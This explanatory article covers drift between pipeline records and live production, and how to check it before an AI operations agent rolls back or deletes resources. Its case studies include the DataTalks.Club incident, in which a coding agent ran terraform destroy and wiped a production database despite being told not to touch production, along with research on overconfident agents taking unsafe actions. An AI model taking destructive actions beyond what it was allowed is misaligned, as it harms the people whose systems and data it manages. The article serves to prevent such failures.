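# Checking production against pipeline records before an AI agent rolls back or deletes anything

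## Why pipeline records and production disagree

Production is the set of servers, programs and databases that a company's customers use. Most software companies change it through an automated process that builds each new version, tests it, installs it and records what it installed. Since about 2025, some of them have also given part of the operating work to agents, programs in which a language model reads a system's condition and acts on it through tools. When a service starts failing, an agent may restart it, return it to an earlier version or, if its permissions allow, delete part of it. The agent bases that choice largely on the records. But engineers also change production by hand, often in a hurry, and then the records are wrong. A consistency check guards against this by comparing what the records list with what is running before the agent may act.

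### Pipelines, rollbacks and state files

A deployment pipeline is the automated process that prepares code changes for production. *Patterns*, a reference page on software delivery by one of the people who first wrote up the idea, traces it to projects at the consultancy ThoughtWorks around 2005, where one team's first deployment to production had taken an entire weekend. When an engineer saves a change to version control, which holds every past version of the code, the pipeline builds a package from it and runs quick automated tests. A package that passes moves on to slower tests, and if it passes those too, it is ready to go into production on demand. The pipeline builds each package only once, so customers get the same package that was tested.

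Today the package is often a container image, which holds a program and everything it needs to run. Putting the package on the servers is a deployment. Strictly, a release happens when customers can use what is in the package, so a team can deploy a feature switched off and release it a week later. In everyday talk, people often use the two words interchangeably, and "We released version 43" usually means that 43 is the last version the pipeline put into production.

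A rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded version. It is popular in emergencies because engineers can do it before they understand the fault. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many servers, it takes one command. According to the manual page *kubectl rollout undo*, the engineer names the service and can also give the number of an older revision. Without a number, the service goes back to the previous deployment. The command determines which deployment is the previous one from the list of versions it reads.

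The servers, networks and databases underneath have records of their own. With infrastructure as code, engineers describe these things in text files, and a tool creates or changes the real ones to match. The leading tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts its market share at 62% and points out that the same infrastructure then exists in three forms: the configuration files, which describe what the engineers want; a state file, in which Terraform records what it has created; and the cloud itself. The cloud keeps no central list, so engineers can look up a server's condition only if they already know the server exists.

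The state file is the least obvious of these. According to HashiCorp's documentation page *State*, its main job is to tie each entry in the Terraform configuration to a real object, such as a server, and Terraform also uses it to work out which changes to make. The file stores a copy of each object's attributes, which Terraform refreshes from the cloud before every operation by default. This is slow on large systems because each query takes hundreds of milliseconds and cloud providers limit how many a customer may send, according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*. Larger users therefore often switch the refresh off, and Terraform then treats the saved copy as "the record of truth", even if it is out of date.

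### What an operations agent reads and does

Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026), made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026 and now sells it as AWS Ops Agent. Microsoft's counterpart is the Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an alert at 3:47 in the morning reports high memory use on a service. The agent queries the monitoring system and finds that memory use has climbed for two hours to 94%. It finds no recent deployments in the deployment history and retrieves a note about an earlier incident that a restart had solved. So it proposes a restart, and either waits for an engineer's approval or, in what Microsoft calls Autonomous mode, goes ahead. Afterwards it confirms that memory use is down to 42%.

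Many such agents run a loop in which the language model writes a step of reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing agents assume their tools return correct results, so a stale result can lead an agent to call a healthy system broken or a broken one healthy. Even an accurate deployment history can lead to the same mistake, because an agent can easily take "no recent deployments", which is true of the pipeline, to mean "nothing has changed".

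Some agents already roll production back on their own. *Fix It Before They Feel It* (saziz_msft, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, describes a demonstration in which a script puts deliberately slow code into production, raising response times from about 50 milliseconds to about 1,500. When the deployment alert fires, the agent compares current response times with a stored baseline. If they are more than 20% worse, it swaps the production copy of the application with a second copy that Azure keeps beside it. In the demonstration's timeline, the swap comes about four seconds after the alert, without human approval. In the steps described, the agent never checks which code or settings either copy holds at that moment. It doesn't need to in this demonstration, because only the script has changed them.

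Vendors limit what their agents can do. Microsoft's agent refuses to run any delete or remove command through Azure's command line. AWS's agent can recommend rolling back a recent code change, but it runs nothing on the customer's infrastructure without approval. Approval gives limited protection against an outdated record, because the approver usually decides on the evidence the agent has gathered, and if a repair is missing from the deployment history, the approver won't see it there either. Agents can also look beyond that history. According to the announcements on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page for its 2026 Ignite conference, a read-only version of the agent examines an application's configuration, revisions, metrics and logs along with its deployment history. An agent can therefore often find out the actual state of production, but it will compare that state with the record before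 acting only if someone has built that step.

### Recorded, live and target state

Recorded state is what the pipeline, the code repository or a tool's state file lists as running. Live state is what is running, as read from production. Target state is what a planned action would leave running. For a rollback, the target is an old entry in the record.

Drift is a difference between recorded and live state. AWS (2025), for example, uses the term more narrowly, for what happens when someone modifies infrastructure through the web console or other direct commands, bypassing the files meant to describe it. This is an out-of-band change, meaning one made outside the pipeline, and it is the most common example of what causes drift. But any difference matters to an agent about to act, whatever caused it.

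HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, an older guide, gives an example of how Terraform handles drift by default. The configuration gives a server a descriptive tag with the value "v1", and someone changes it to "v2" in the web console. The next time an engineer runs a Terraform plan, it proposes one change, from "v2" back to "v1", because Terraform is designed to treat the configuration as correct and change production to match. AWS's own infrastructure tool, CloudFormation, can also overwrite a manual change, but without detecting it, because its standard preview compares the new template with the last one deployed and leaves out the live state. AWS added a preview that includes the live state in November 2025.

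### Where drift comes from

Drift can start when engineers bypass their own tooling for good reasons, and Yang and colleagues heard of several such situations in interviews with a major cloud provider. During an incident, engineers need a fix at once, and running a direct command is quicker than editing, reviewing and deploying a file. When they tune performance, they try many settings, and writing and deploying code for each one is far more work than clicking a button. When they debug a live system, they switch on extra logging, tracing or a temporary dashboard, which infrastructure as code does little to support. In each situation, drift arises because nobody copies the change back into the files afterwards.

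Yang and colleagues call these changes "valid". An emergency repair to production, or hotfix, can be the most valuable thing running there, while extra logging that somebody forgot to switch off is worth nothing and may cost money. A tool that only detects a difference between the live value and the file cannot distinguish the two. The interviews describe kinds of situation but not how often each occurs, so they don't show what share of drift a company would want to keep. They are still enough to show that an agent should not treat all drift as damage, which is the default in the tag example. Yang and colleagues built a system, NSync, that writes manual changes back into the files.

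Drift also occurs without human involvement. The clearest example is automatic scaling, where the system is doing what its owners asked. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes a controller that sets the number of running copies of a service based on measurements such as load. If the service's description file also specifies a number, the two soon differ. The Kubernetes documentation change *Add recommendation for Deployment when HPA is enabled* warns that applying any edit to the file will then also reset the number of copies, possibly while the service is busy. It recommends removing the number from the file so that the record no longer specifies a property that something else controls.

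Abuzakuk and colleagues add automated software updates to the list. For instance, a cloud provider may move a database to a newer minor version during a maintenance window, while the customer's files still specify the old one. They also describe resources that are only partly created. A bug in the tool, one of its plug-ins or the cloud's own interface can leave a server without its firewall rules, or apply a permission to only some services. Because no error is reported, the record still shows a completed deployment.

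The trading firm Knight Capital had this problem in 2012, with people doing every step by hand. Knight was replacing old code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, and a technician missed one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that nobody at the firm noticed, according to its order as quoted in jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. When the market opened on 1 August, incoming orders triggered the old code on the eighth server. According to the SEC (2013), Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

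The staff's rollback during those 45 minutes went wrong. *Knightmare* (Seven, 2014), a retelling from public reports, recounts that they suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, after which the old code was active on all eight. Knight had no pipeline record, but the staff's mistaken belief that the deployment had finished misled them as an incorrect record could have. Their remedy would have been reasonable if the deployment had finished.

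### The checkout example

Every later step uses the following invented example. An online shop runs a checkout service, which takes customers' payments. The pipeline has released version 43, which consists of image B and a request limit of 50 (a cap on the traffic the service accepts). Version 42 had image A and the same limit.

Both versions contain a bug that charges some customers twice. At 11:00 an engineer fixes it by manually installing a corrected image, C, in production. The engineer also raises the request limit to 200. Neither change goes through the pipeline, and nobody records either one.

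| | Image | Request limit | Double-charging bug | In the pipeline's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 42 | A | 50 | present | yes, as the previous version |
| Version 43 | B | 50 | present | yes, as the current version |
| Running since 11:00 | C | 200 | fixed | no |

At 14:00 the share of requests that fail rises from 0.2% to 3%. An agent responding to the alert can see the live error rate and the pipeline's history, which lists version 43 as the newest entry and version 42 just before it. Nothing so far links the errors to version 43 or to the engineer's work at 11:00. The agent has to decide whether to roll back to version 42.

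The recorded state is image B with a limit of 50, the live state is image C with a limit of 200, and the target state is image A with a limit of 50. The rollback would therefore replace image C with image A and cut the limit from 200 to 50, although according to the record it only replaces image B with image A. The agent computes its action from the record and applies it to production, so the action is reliable only if the two agree on the properties it touches. If the engineer had also renamed a tag on one of the servers, that would be drift too, but the agent could safely ignore it because this rollback would leave the tag alone. A useful check therefore has to compare the states property by property.

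## How a decision that is right by the record does damage

In the checkout example, the agent has only the jump in failed requests and the pipeline's history. An engineer woken by the same alert would probably start with the most recent change, which is version 43 in the history. The obvious remedy is to return to version 42, which ran before it and can be restored with one command. The agent does this, and makes two errors in doing so.

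### Two errors from one missing entry

The agent suspected version 43 because the history didn't show that an engineer had changed the service again at 11:00. It then erased the engineer's change, because a rollback installs image A over whatever is running. If the history had included the 11:00 change, the agent would have had a more recent change to suspect, and it would have known that going back to version 42 meant removing a repair.

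The damage depends on what caused the failing requests, which the agent doesn't know. If image C caused them, the rollback clears the errors, but the shop goes back to charging some customers twice. If the agent then checks the error rate, it will conclude that the rollback succeeded, because a double charge is two successful payments.

Suppose the errors came from somewhere else, such as the bank that processes the cards. The rollback doesn't fix them, but it brings back the double charging and restores the old request limit. If traffic now exceeds that limit, the service starts rejecting customers' requests and the error rate rises further. An agent could easily take that as a reason to go back to version 41.

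A more careful investigation might not have helped. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent that investigates incidents at Meta and leaves the repairs to people. The paper treats a software change that coincides with a failure as support for a hypothesis, never as proof. It accepts an empty search result as evidence only if the search had the right target, time range and permissions, and then only for what the search covered. The checkout agent's search for deployments after version 43 ran properly and correctly found none, but it covered only the pipeline, and the agent needed to know about production.

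Even with these precautions, Diviner identified the exact cause in only 45% of the investigations that Meta scored. An agent that rolls back on suspicion will therefore often undo the wrong change, so what the rollback overwrites matters a great deal.

Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, measured the harm a single wrong record can do. They gave a coding agent 150 tasks with stored notes about its surroundings, then falsified one note per task and changed nothing else. In one example, the note wrongly lists a shared branch of the code as unprotected, so the agent force-overwrites the branch instead of asking for a review. Across the tasks, correct and safe outcomes fell from 80.7% to 38.7%, and the share of runs with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%. When a second program checked the notes that the plan depended on and corrected the false ones before the agent acted,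 93.3% of outcomes were correct and none were unsafe.

The researchers designed these tests around the falsified notes, so the figures show how much damage a bad record can do when a decision depends on it, but give little indication of how often that happens. They also reviewed 100 real coding sessions and found 40 probable cases in which an agent kept relying on old information after evidence against it had appeared.

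### Knight Capital, August 2012

People make the same two errors. At the trading firm Knight Capital, a technician missed one of eight servers, and staff then made the problem worse by removing code that worked. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how that could happen.

The old code on the servers was a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges until a counter showed that the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight's developers took the marker on incoming orders that had once switched on Power Peg and reused it to switch on the new feature.

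It did so on the seven servers with the new code, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter to stop it. Knight's staff then uninstalled the new code from the seven good servers. Customers' orders kept arriving with the marker set, so Power Peg, which was still on those servers, began to run there too. Like the checkout agent, the staff had removed the newest change they knew of, but that change was the part of the system that worked.

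According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the deployment could have found the missed server and prevented the event, but Knight had no written procedure that required one. Once the trouble had started, comparing the eight servers would have shown that one differed from the other seven, a strong hint about where to look.

Knight also had other evidence before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff, citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC.

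### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. It ran on AWS, and he managed it with Terraform. On the evening of 26 February 2026, an agent deleted the platform, as Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

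He was moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code advised him to give the new project its own Terraform setup. He added it to the existing one instead, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He started at about 10 pm on a new computer, forgetting that the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Claude Code ran a plan and began to apply it. He recalled in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the plan listed about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. By the time he realized this, Claude Code was already creating them, because he had switched off its requests for permission. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some programmers prefer to let the agent make more decisions on its own, partly because it saves time.

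Grigorev stopped the run and asked why it was creating so many resources. Without the state file, Terraform had treated the account as empty and started building everything again, so some duplicates now existed. He told Claude Code to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it explicitly not to touch production and to show him the list first.

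While the agent worked, Grigorev went to the old computer, archived the Terraform folder with its state file and copied it across. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that this replaced that evening's state file with the older one.

Some of the duplicates were hard to delete one at a time, so the agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, a command that deletes everything the state file lists. It argued that Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let the agent go ahead. At around 11 pm he found the course platform offline. The database was gone, and so were the network, the server cluster, the load balancers and the gateway machine he used to reach them.

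He wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 am. But AWS had deleted the backups along with the database, as the deletion request specified. The event log still listed the latest backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS's staff found a copy on their side that he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of students' answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

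Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent, and on backups without fully testing that he could restore them. Most of the steps he or the agent took that evening had a sensible reason at the time, so it helps to ask which of them a consistency check would have stopped.

Checking the recorded state against production would have stopped the first plan, because the record was empty and production held a complete course platform. The check would have needed its own inventory of the account, though, since Terraform's usual refresh only updates objects in the state file, and that file was empty. Even a crude comparison of the number of planned resources with the number expected would have been enough. Grigorev made that comparison himself, but only after the agent had started creating resources.

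The same check, run again just before `terraform destroy`, could have passed, because the restored state file described the platform that was really running. But Grigorev wanted to delete the duplicates, and the command would delete production, which was what the file listed. The file can't have listed any of the duplicates, because they were about an hour old at most and the file was older than that.

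An inventory of the account might have turned up duplicates that weren't in the file, but duplicates are normal in the middle of a clean-up and might not have alarmed anyone. To catch this error, a check must compare what the command is about to remove with a written list of what the person intends to delete. Grigorev had asked for a list when the agent was deleting things individually, but `terraform destroy` took its list from the state file.

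### Three kinds of mismatch

These cases involve three different faults in the record, and a comparison with production doesn't detect them equally well.

| Kind of mismatch | Example | What a comparison with production finds | Where the missing information is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production changed and the record did not | The checkout hotfix | Different values: image C for image B, a limit of 200 for 50 | In production, and in the engineer's memory |
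| The record is missing or old | The absent state file on Grigorev's new computer | Running resources that the record doesn't list | In a better copy of the record |
| The record belongs to something else | The course platform's state file in the folder used for the clean-up | Possibly no difference at all | In the purpose of the task |

When production has changed and the record hasn't, there may be no correct record anywhere. Image C exists in production and perhaps on the engineer's laptop, and the pipeline can't recreate it. Overwriting production is then especially damaging, because it may destroy both the only copy of the repair and the only evidence that someone made one. Knight had the reverse problem. The staff believed the deployment had finished, but one server hadn't changed. Comparing what is believed to be deployed with what the servers are running reveals the mismatch in both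 cases.

A missing or old record is usually easier to fix, because a good one exists and only has to be found. It is dangerous because tools treat whatever copy they have as complete. When its state file was missing, Terraform treated the account as empty. If a checkout agent read a saved copy of the deployment history that ended at version 42, it would conclude that the previous version was 41 and roll back to that.

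A record can be accurate and up to date but still be the wrong one for the task because it describes something else. Comparing it with production can't reveal that mistake. In Grigorev's case, the agent was in the right account but had the wrong list of resources. Agents have also acted in the wrong environment. A check for this kind of mistake has to establish what the record describes and whether the action is supposed to affect it.

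One kind can also lead to another. Grigorev's record was missing, so he reasonably fetched the old state file. After the agent unpacked it into the working folder, he had a record that was complete but described the wrong things.

### Why a confidence score does not help

It seems sensible to let an agent act alone only when it is sure, and *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) describes such a rule. The agent gives each action it proposes a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a policy engine, a program that applies written rules, decides whether the action may go ahead. The engine allows a rollback if the score is above 0.8 and the environment is a canary, a trial release that receives a small part of the traffic. Otherwise it asks for human approval or refuses.

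In their sample output, the agent proposes a rollback with a confidence of 0.91, citing response times above 200 milliseconds and an error rate that has risen by 3.2%. Both measure the service's performance and don't show which image or settings are running, so the agent could produce the same output with an unrecorded hotfix in place.

Restricting the rule to canaries gives some protection. The pipeline has only just installed a canary's new version, so there has been little time for anyone to change it by hand, and few customers are using it. The checkout service is in full production, so the rule would send its rollback to a person. For hotfixes, the score adds nothing to the protection the canary condition already gives.

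The agent computes its confidence from the evidence it has read. Suppose two shops have the same error rates and deployment history, but the first is running version 43, as its record shows, and the second is running the engineer's image C. An agent that reads only the metrics and the history will be equally confident in both shops. No confidence threshold, whether 0.8 or 0.95, can block the harmful rollback in the second shop without also blocking the one in the first.

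Better calibration doesn't solve this. An agent is well calibrated if about 80% of the actions it rates at 0.8 turn out to be right. Suppose the record is correct in 90% of cases that look like this one, and a rollback is right in 95% of those. Suppose that in the other 10%, production has an unrecorded hotfix and a rollback is never right. A perfectly calibrated agent will then report 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. That is above the 0.8 threshold, so the agent is allowed to roll back every time, even when that destroys a hotfix. Its score is accurate on average but is the same with or without a hotfix, which the agent could detect by checking the running image once.

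In practice, agents have been poorly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate whether finished code changes were correct, using 100 programming tasks and three leading models of late 2025. The agents built on Gemini 3 Pro put the chance of success at 77% on average, when the true rate was 22%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the figures were 73% and 35%. The agents also gave similar estimates to successes and failures, so a high estimate was weak evidence that a change was correct. Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence but didn't remove it. Newer models may judge their own work better, but the checkout agent would still have no evidence of the hotfix.

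Letting the agent look up more information can make it more confident when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small language model's confidence with and without tools, on questions it got wrong either way. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after training with a search tool. On a set of mathematics problems, training with a tool that ran code lowered it from 0.97 to 0.87. Reading a deployment history is closer to searching than to running code, but these results come from a single model with 3 billion parameters, which was not managing a production system.

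Peng and colleagues point out that safeguards that make an agent ask a question when it is unsure don't trigger if it is sure of a plan based on an outdated record. A record from a trusted source can still be outdated. The checkout pipeline's history is genuine and nobody has tampered with it, but it has been wrong about production since 11:00.

*The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes systems that Microsoft used to diagnose faults in Azure's networks long before language models were involved. They added up weighted warning signs and picked the component with the highest total as the cause. Something in a large network is always slightly faulty, so these systems picked a component even when the network hadn't caused the problem. Between 18% and 22% of their diagnoses were false alarms, and adjusting the weights to reduce one kind of error increased another.

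The replacement, CoreSec, uses fixed rules. Engineers mark certain signals as requisite for a given type of fault, and if one of them is missing or too old, CoreSec won't identify that type of component as the cause, however strong the other signs are. Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, false alarms fell below 1%. The share of incidents in which CoreSec gave no answer fell from 10% to 1.5%. CoreSec also added rules based on the network's layout, so abstaining can't explain all of the drop in false alarms. A rollback rule could likewise require a fresh reading of production before the agent acts, whatever the agent's confidence score.

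## What to compare before a rollback

The checkout agent plans to roll back to version 42. First, a check must determine whether the rollback would overwrite anything missing from the record. The check lists everything the rollback will change and picks a value that identifies each item. It then reads each value from production and compares it with the corresponding values in the record and in version 42.

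### Listing what the rollback touches

The list starts from the planned action because a check on all of production would be slow and would almost never pass. A company may run thousands of resources, and at almost any time a few of them have drifted. The rollback to version 42 changes only the image and the request limit.

Most real services have more entries:

| Item | Value that identifies it | Where to read the live value |
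|---|---|---|
| Program | Digest of the container image (explained below) | The running containers |
| Configuration | Each setting, or a hash of the whole file | The running service |
| Database structure | Number of the last structural change | The database |
| Feature flags | Whether each flag is on, and for which customers | The service that stores the flags |
| Infrastructure | Properties such as memory size and firewall rules | The cloud provider's programming interface |

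A rollback usually leaves the database and the feature flags (switches that turn part of a program on or off without a new deployment) unchanged, so they are easy to forget, but the older program still has to work with them. If version 43 had renamed a column in the payments database, version 42 would look for the old name and fail. The target value for the database is the structure that version 42 requires.

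Knight Capital's staff had this problem with the reused marker on incoming orders, which was in effect a flag. If they had listed the marker next to the code they were removing, someone might have looked up what it did in the older version.

The live value should come from what is actually running. Kubernetes, for example, stores a description of what each service should run, then starts containers to match. During a deployment, or after one has failed halfway, the description can list a new image while customers are still using the old one. So the check should read the digest from every running container. If the copies differ, as Knight's eight servers did, the item has no single live value, which is itself a reason to stop.

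A check can also look in the wrong place. HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state* demonstrates this by creating a server in one AWS region and then changing a setting so that Terraform looks in another. Terraform doesn't find the server's ID there and reports the server as deleted, although it is running normally. A check should therefore save the account and region with each value, and confirm any "not found" result before relying on it. It shouldn't count an item as a match if it couldn't read the value.

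### Version labels and digests

The version label, a tag such as "43", is the easiest value to compare, but it is weak evidence of what is running because engineers can later move the tag to a different image. The image's digest is stronger evidence. It is a hash, a string computed from every byte of the image's content, so in practice two different images never share one. The Kubernetes documentation on images makes the same distinction between movable tags and fixed digests.

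If the engineer had uploaded image C under the existing tag "43" at 11:00, the record and production would both show "43", and comparing tags would reveal no mismatch. Comparing digests would show that production was running image C while the record listed image B.

Attackers have also used movable tags. In March 2026 they compromised the add-on that runs Trivy, a security scanner, in other projects' pipelines. Many of those projects referred to the add-on by a Git tag. According to CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer*, someone can point such a tag at different code without visibly changing its name, the release page or the dates. The Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* now recommends that projects refer to code by its full hash. Tags on container images have the same weakness as these tags on source code.

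Digests take more work than tags because nobody knows an image's digest until after publishing it, as Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* points out, so the deployment files need an update after every build. The pipeline also has to save the digest when it deploys so that it can be checked later. If the history contains only the tag "43", the check can find which image has that tag today, but that may not be the image the pipeline installed. Similarly, if the rollback target is recorded only as "42" and someone has moved that tag, the rollback will install an image that never ran as version 42.

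An image built for several types of processor has one digest for the whole set and another for each processor's version. The record and the live reading must use the same one, or the comparison can raise a false alarm.

### The five cases

For each item on the list, the check now has three values: the recorded value (R), the live value (L), and the target value (T). There are five possible cases: all three are equal, only R differs, only L differs, only T differs, or all three differ from each other.

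| Case | Values | What the rollback does to this item |
|---|---|---|
| No change | R = L = T | Nothing |
| Intended change | R = L, but T differs | Replaces the recorded value, as planned |
| Harmless drift | L = T, but R differs | Nothing, because production already has the target value |
| Erased drift | R = T, but L differs | Overwrites an unrecorded change with the recorded value |
| Conflict | R, L and T all differ | Overwrites an unrecorded change with a third value |

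The checkout rollback has one item of erased drift and one conflict:

| Item | R | L | T | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request limit | 50 | 200 | 50 | Erased drift |
| Image | B | C | A | Conflict |

If the engineer had done nothing at 11:00, the limit would be 50 in all three columns and the image would be B, B and A. The rollback would then make only the intended change, which is what the agent expects from reading the record.

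The rollback overwrites no unrecorded change if, for every item on the list, either production still has the value that the pipeline set (L = R) or the rollback leaves the item as it is (L = T). The rollback should stop if any item fails this test.

Comparing only two values can't replace this rule. A tool that compares only R and T finds no difference in the request limit, because versions 42 and 43 both set it to 50. It therefore misses erased drift, and an agent using it would describe the rollback as only an image change. Comparing L with T shows that the limit will fall from 200 to 50, but the result would be the same if the pipeline had set the 200, so this comparison can't distinguish erased drift from an intended change. Comparing R with L finds both of the engineer's changes, but not whether the rollback would overwrite them.

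Harmless drift doesn't block the rollback, but it can make the rollback pointless. Suppose the engineer had reinstalled image A by hand at 11:00. The live and target images would then be the same, and the agent could conclude that requests are failing with image A already in place, so rolling back to it can't fix them.

The five cases still can't show whether the drift is worth keeping, since the engineer may simply have mistyped the limit of 200.

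### CloudFormation's drift-aware change sets

AWS has built this comparison into CloudFormation, which manages resources in groups called stacks, each described by a template, and previews planned updates as change sets. A standard change set compares only the last deployed template (R) with the new one (T). A drift-aware change set, available since November 2025, also reads the live state (L) when the preview is created. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* calls R the previous deployment state, L the actual state and T the desired state.

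AWS's *Safely Handle Configuration Drift with CloudFormation Drift-Aware Change Sets* gives the example of a small program with 128 MB of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises this to 512 MB in the web console. Later, a developer who doesn't know about the outage sets the template to 256 MB. Comparing the two templates shows an increase from 128 to 256 MB, but the update would halve the memory in production and might bring back the outage. The drift-aware preview shows all three numbers, so the team cancels the update and changes the template to 512 MB. The next preview lists the action "Sync with live", which means the update will correct CloudFormation's records without changing the program.

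An agent can read the same preview as structured data. AWS describes the fields in its user guide and in two reference pages, AWS's *ResourceChange* and AWS's *ResourceTargetDefinition*. The most useful ones for a check are these:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `PreviousValue` | R, for a property that has drifted |
| `ActualValue` | L, for a property that has drifted |
| `AfterValue` | T |
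| `BeforeValueFrom` | Whether the "before" value comes from production or from the last deployment |
| `ResourceDriftStatus` | Whether the resource is in sync, modified or deleted, or whether CloudFormation couldn't determine this |
| `Replacement` | Whether CloudFormation will create a new resource and delete the old one |

`Replacement` needs attention because CloudFormation lists a replacement as a "Modify" action, so an agent that looks only for "Remove" could approve an update that deletes a database and creates an empty one in its place. The `PolicyAction` field shows whether CloudFormation will delete the old resource, keep it or save a copy first. According to the reference pages, CloudFormation can also cut off large values, so two long settings that differ only near the end could look identical.

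`BeforeValueFrom` matters because CloudFormation can't always read the live value. For passwords and other secrets, CloudFormation uses the value from the previous deployment instead. It does the same for whole resources of unsupported types. These include any type without drift detection and 27 others that AWS lists, such as a database proxy and a type of message-streaming cluster. In all these cases, the drift-aware preview compares R with T, so it again misses erased drift. If the engineer in the checkout example had changed a password by hand, the preview would not show it. A check should therefore count a property as compared only if `BeforeValueFrom` is `ACTUAL_STATE`, and should report the others as unchecked.

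Previewing a drift-aware change set does not protect manual changes if the change set is then executed. In `REVERT_DRIFT` mode, AWS CloudFormation brings every resource in the stack into line with the template, including resources whose template entries nobody has edited. Classmethod's *I tried drift repair using CloudFormation's new feature "Drift-Aware Change Sets"* (2025) tested this on a storage bucket that the template required to keep old versions of its files. The tester switched that feature off by hand and left the template unchanged. A standard change set came back empty, so executing it would have left the manual change in place. The drift-aware change set listed the difference, and executing it switched the feature back on.

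So an agent that executes a drift-aware change set without acting on the preview can destroy more manual work than an agent using the old kind. Classmethod suggests running drift-aware mode on a schedule to keep the configuration correct. That is reasonable for stacks that nobody ever repairs by hand in an emergency, but on other stacks each scheduled run would erase any hotfixes made since the last one.

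Sometimes the owners want that overwrite. In another AWS example, a developer opens a port in a firewall to debug an application and forgets to close it. The template has never allowed that port, so R and T are equal and L differs, as with the checkout request limit, but here the overwrite closes a security hole.

When a drift-aware update fails, CloudFormation also restores the resources to their actual state before the update, including manual changes, instead of reverting to the previous template. This is an improvement, but it helps only if CloudFormation detects a failure. In the checkout example, image A would install and start without any error.

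### How Helm handles manual changes

Helm installs and updates applications on Kubernetes. It keeps a history of releases, each with a manifest that describes what should run, and its rollback command applies an older manifest. Its developers have twice changed how it treats manual edits.

Helm 2 compared the old manifest with the new one and sent Kubernetes only the differences. Helm's list of changes since that version gives an example in which a developer accidentally scales an application from three running copies to none. A colleague finds the site down and runs a rollback. Both manifests specify three copies, so Helm 2 finds nothing to change and the site stays down. Helm 3 also checks the live state, so it detects that no copies are running and restores all three.

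Helm 3 can detect erased drift, one of the five cases, and then erases the drift. That is right for the coffee accident but wrong for the checkout service. Helm 2 would have installed image A there but left the request limit at 200, because both versions of the manifest set it to 50. Helm 3 would also cut the limit to 50. It reads the live state to work out how to reach the target and doesn't check whether the rollback should go ahead, so a three-way merge can't replace a three-way comparison.

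In a second Helm example, another program has added a helper container to the application, and neither manifest lists it. Helm 2 removes the container during the next update, while Helm 3 keeps it. CloudFormation removed an unlisted firewall rule but, according to AWS, leaves unlisted tags alone. Because tools differ, the list of what a rollback will change should come from a preview by the tool that will carry it out. For Helm, that means using `--dry-run=server`, because `--dry-run=client` doesn't connect to the cluster.

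Helm 4 came out in November 2025 (CNCF, *Major update introduces new features while maintaining Helm's role in Kubernetes*, 2025). It leaves the merging to Kubernetes, through a feature called server-side apply. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains that Kubernetes records which program last set each field of an object. If a second program tries to apply a different value, Kubernetes refuses the request and reports a conflict. If it applies the same value, the two programs share the field.

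This nearly matches the rule above, because Kubernetes allows harmless drift and blocks changes that would overwrite another program's value. If the checkout engineer had edited the image and the limit with Kubernetes' own command-line tool, a Helm 4 rollback would stop at both. The feature's design proposal, *Utilize Server Side Apply for installs/upgrades* (Jenkins, 2023), specifies that Helm reports the conflicting fields to the user and overwrites them only with the `--force-conflicts` option.

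This protection doesn't apply in several cases. Helm's overview of version 4 notes that applications first installed with Helm 3 keep the older method by default, even after the company upgrades to Helm 4. Kubernetes records which program set a field, not which person, so if the engineer had installed the hotfix by running Helm from a laptop, Helm would own the fields and there would be no conflict. Commands that update an object directly, without server-side apply, never run into a conflict.

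Forcing changes through also makes sense for some automation. Rancher's Fleet, which manages applications across many Kubernetes clusters, moved to Helm 4 in March 2026. Its release notes, Rancher's *v0.15.0* (2026), warn that drift correction may not work as expected and suggest setting `force=true`. An agent should not have the equivalent option for rollbacks, at least not without approval from someone who has read the list of conflicts.

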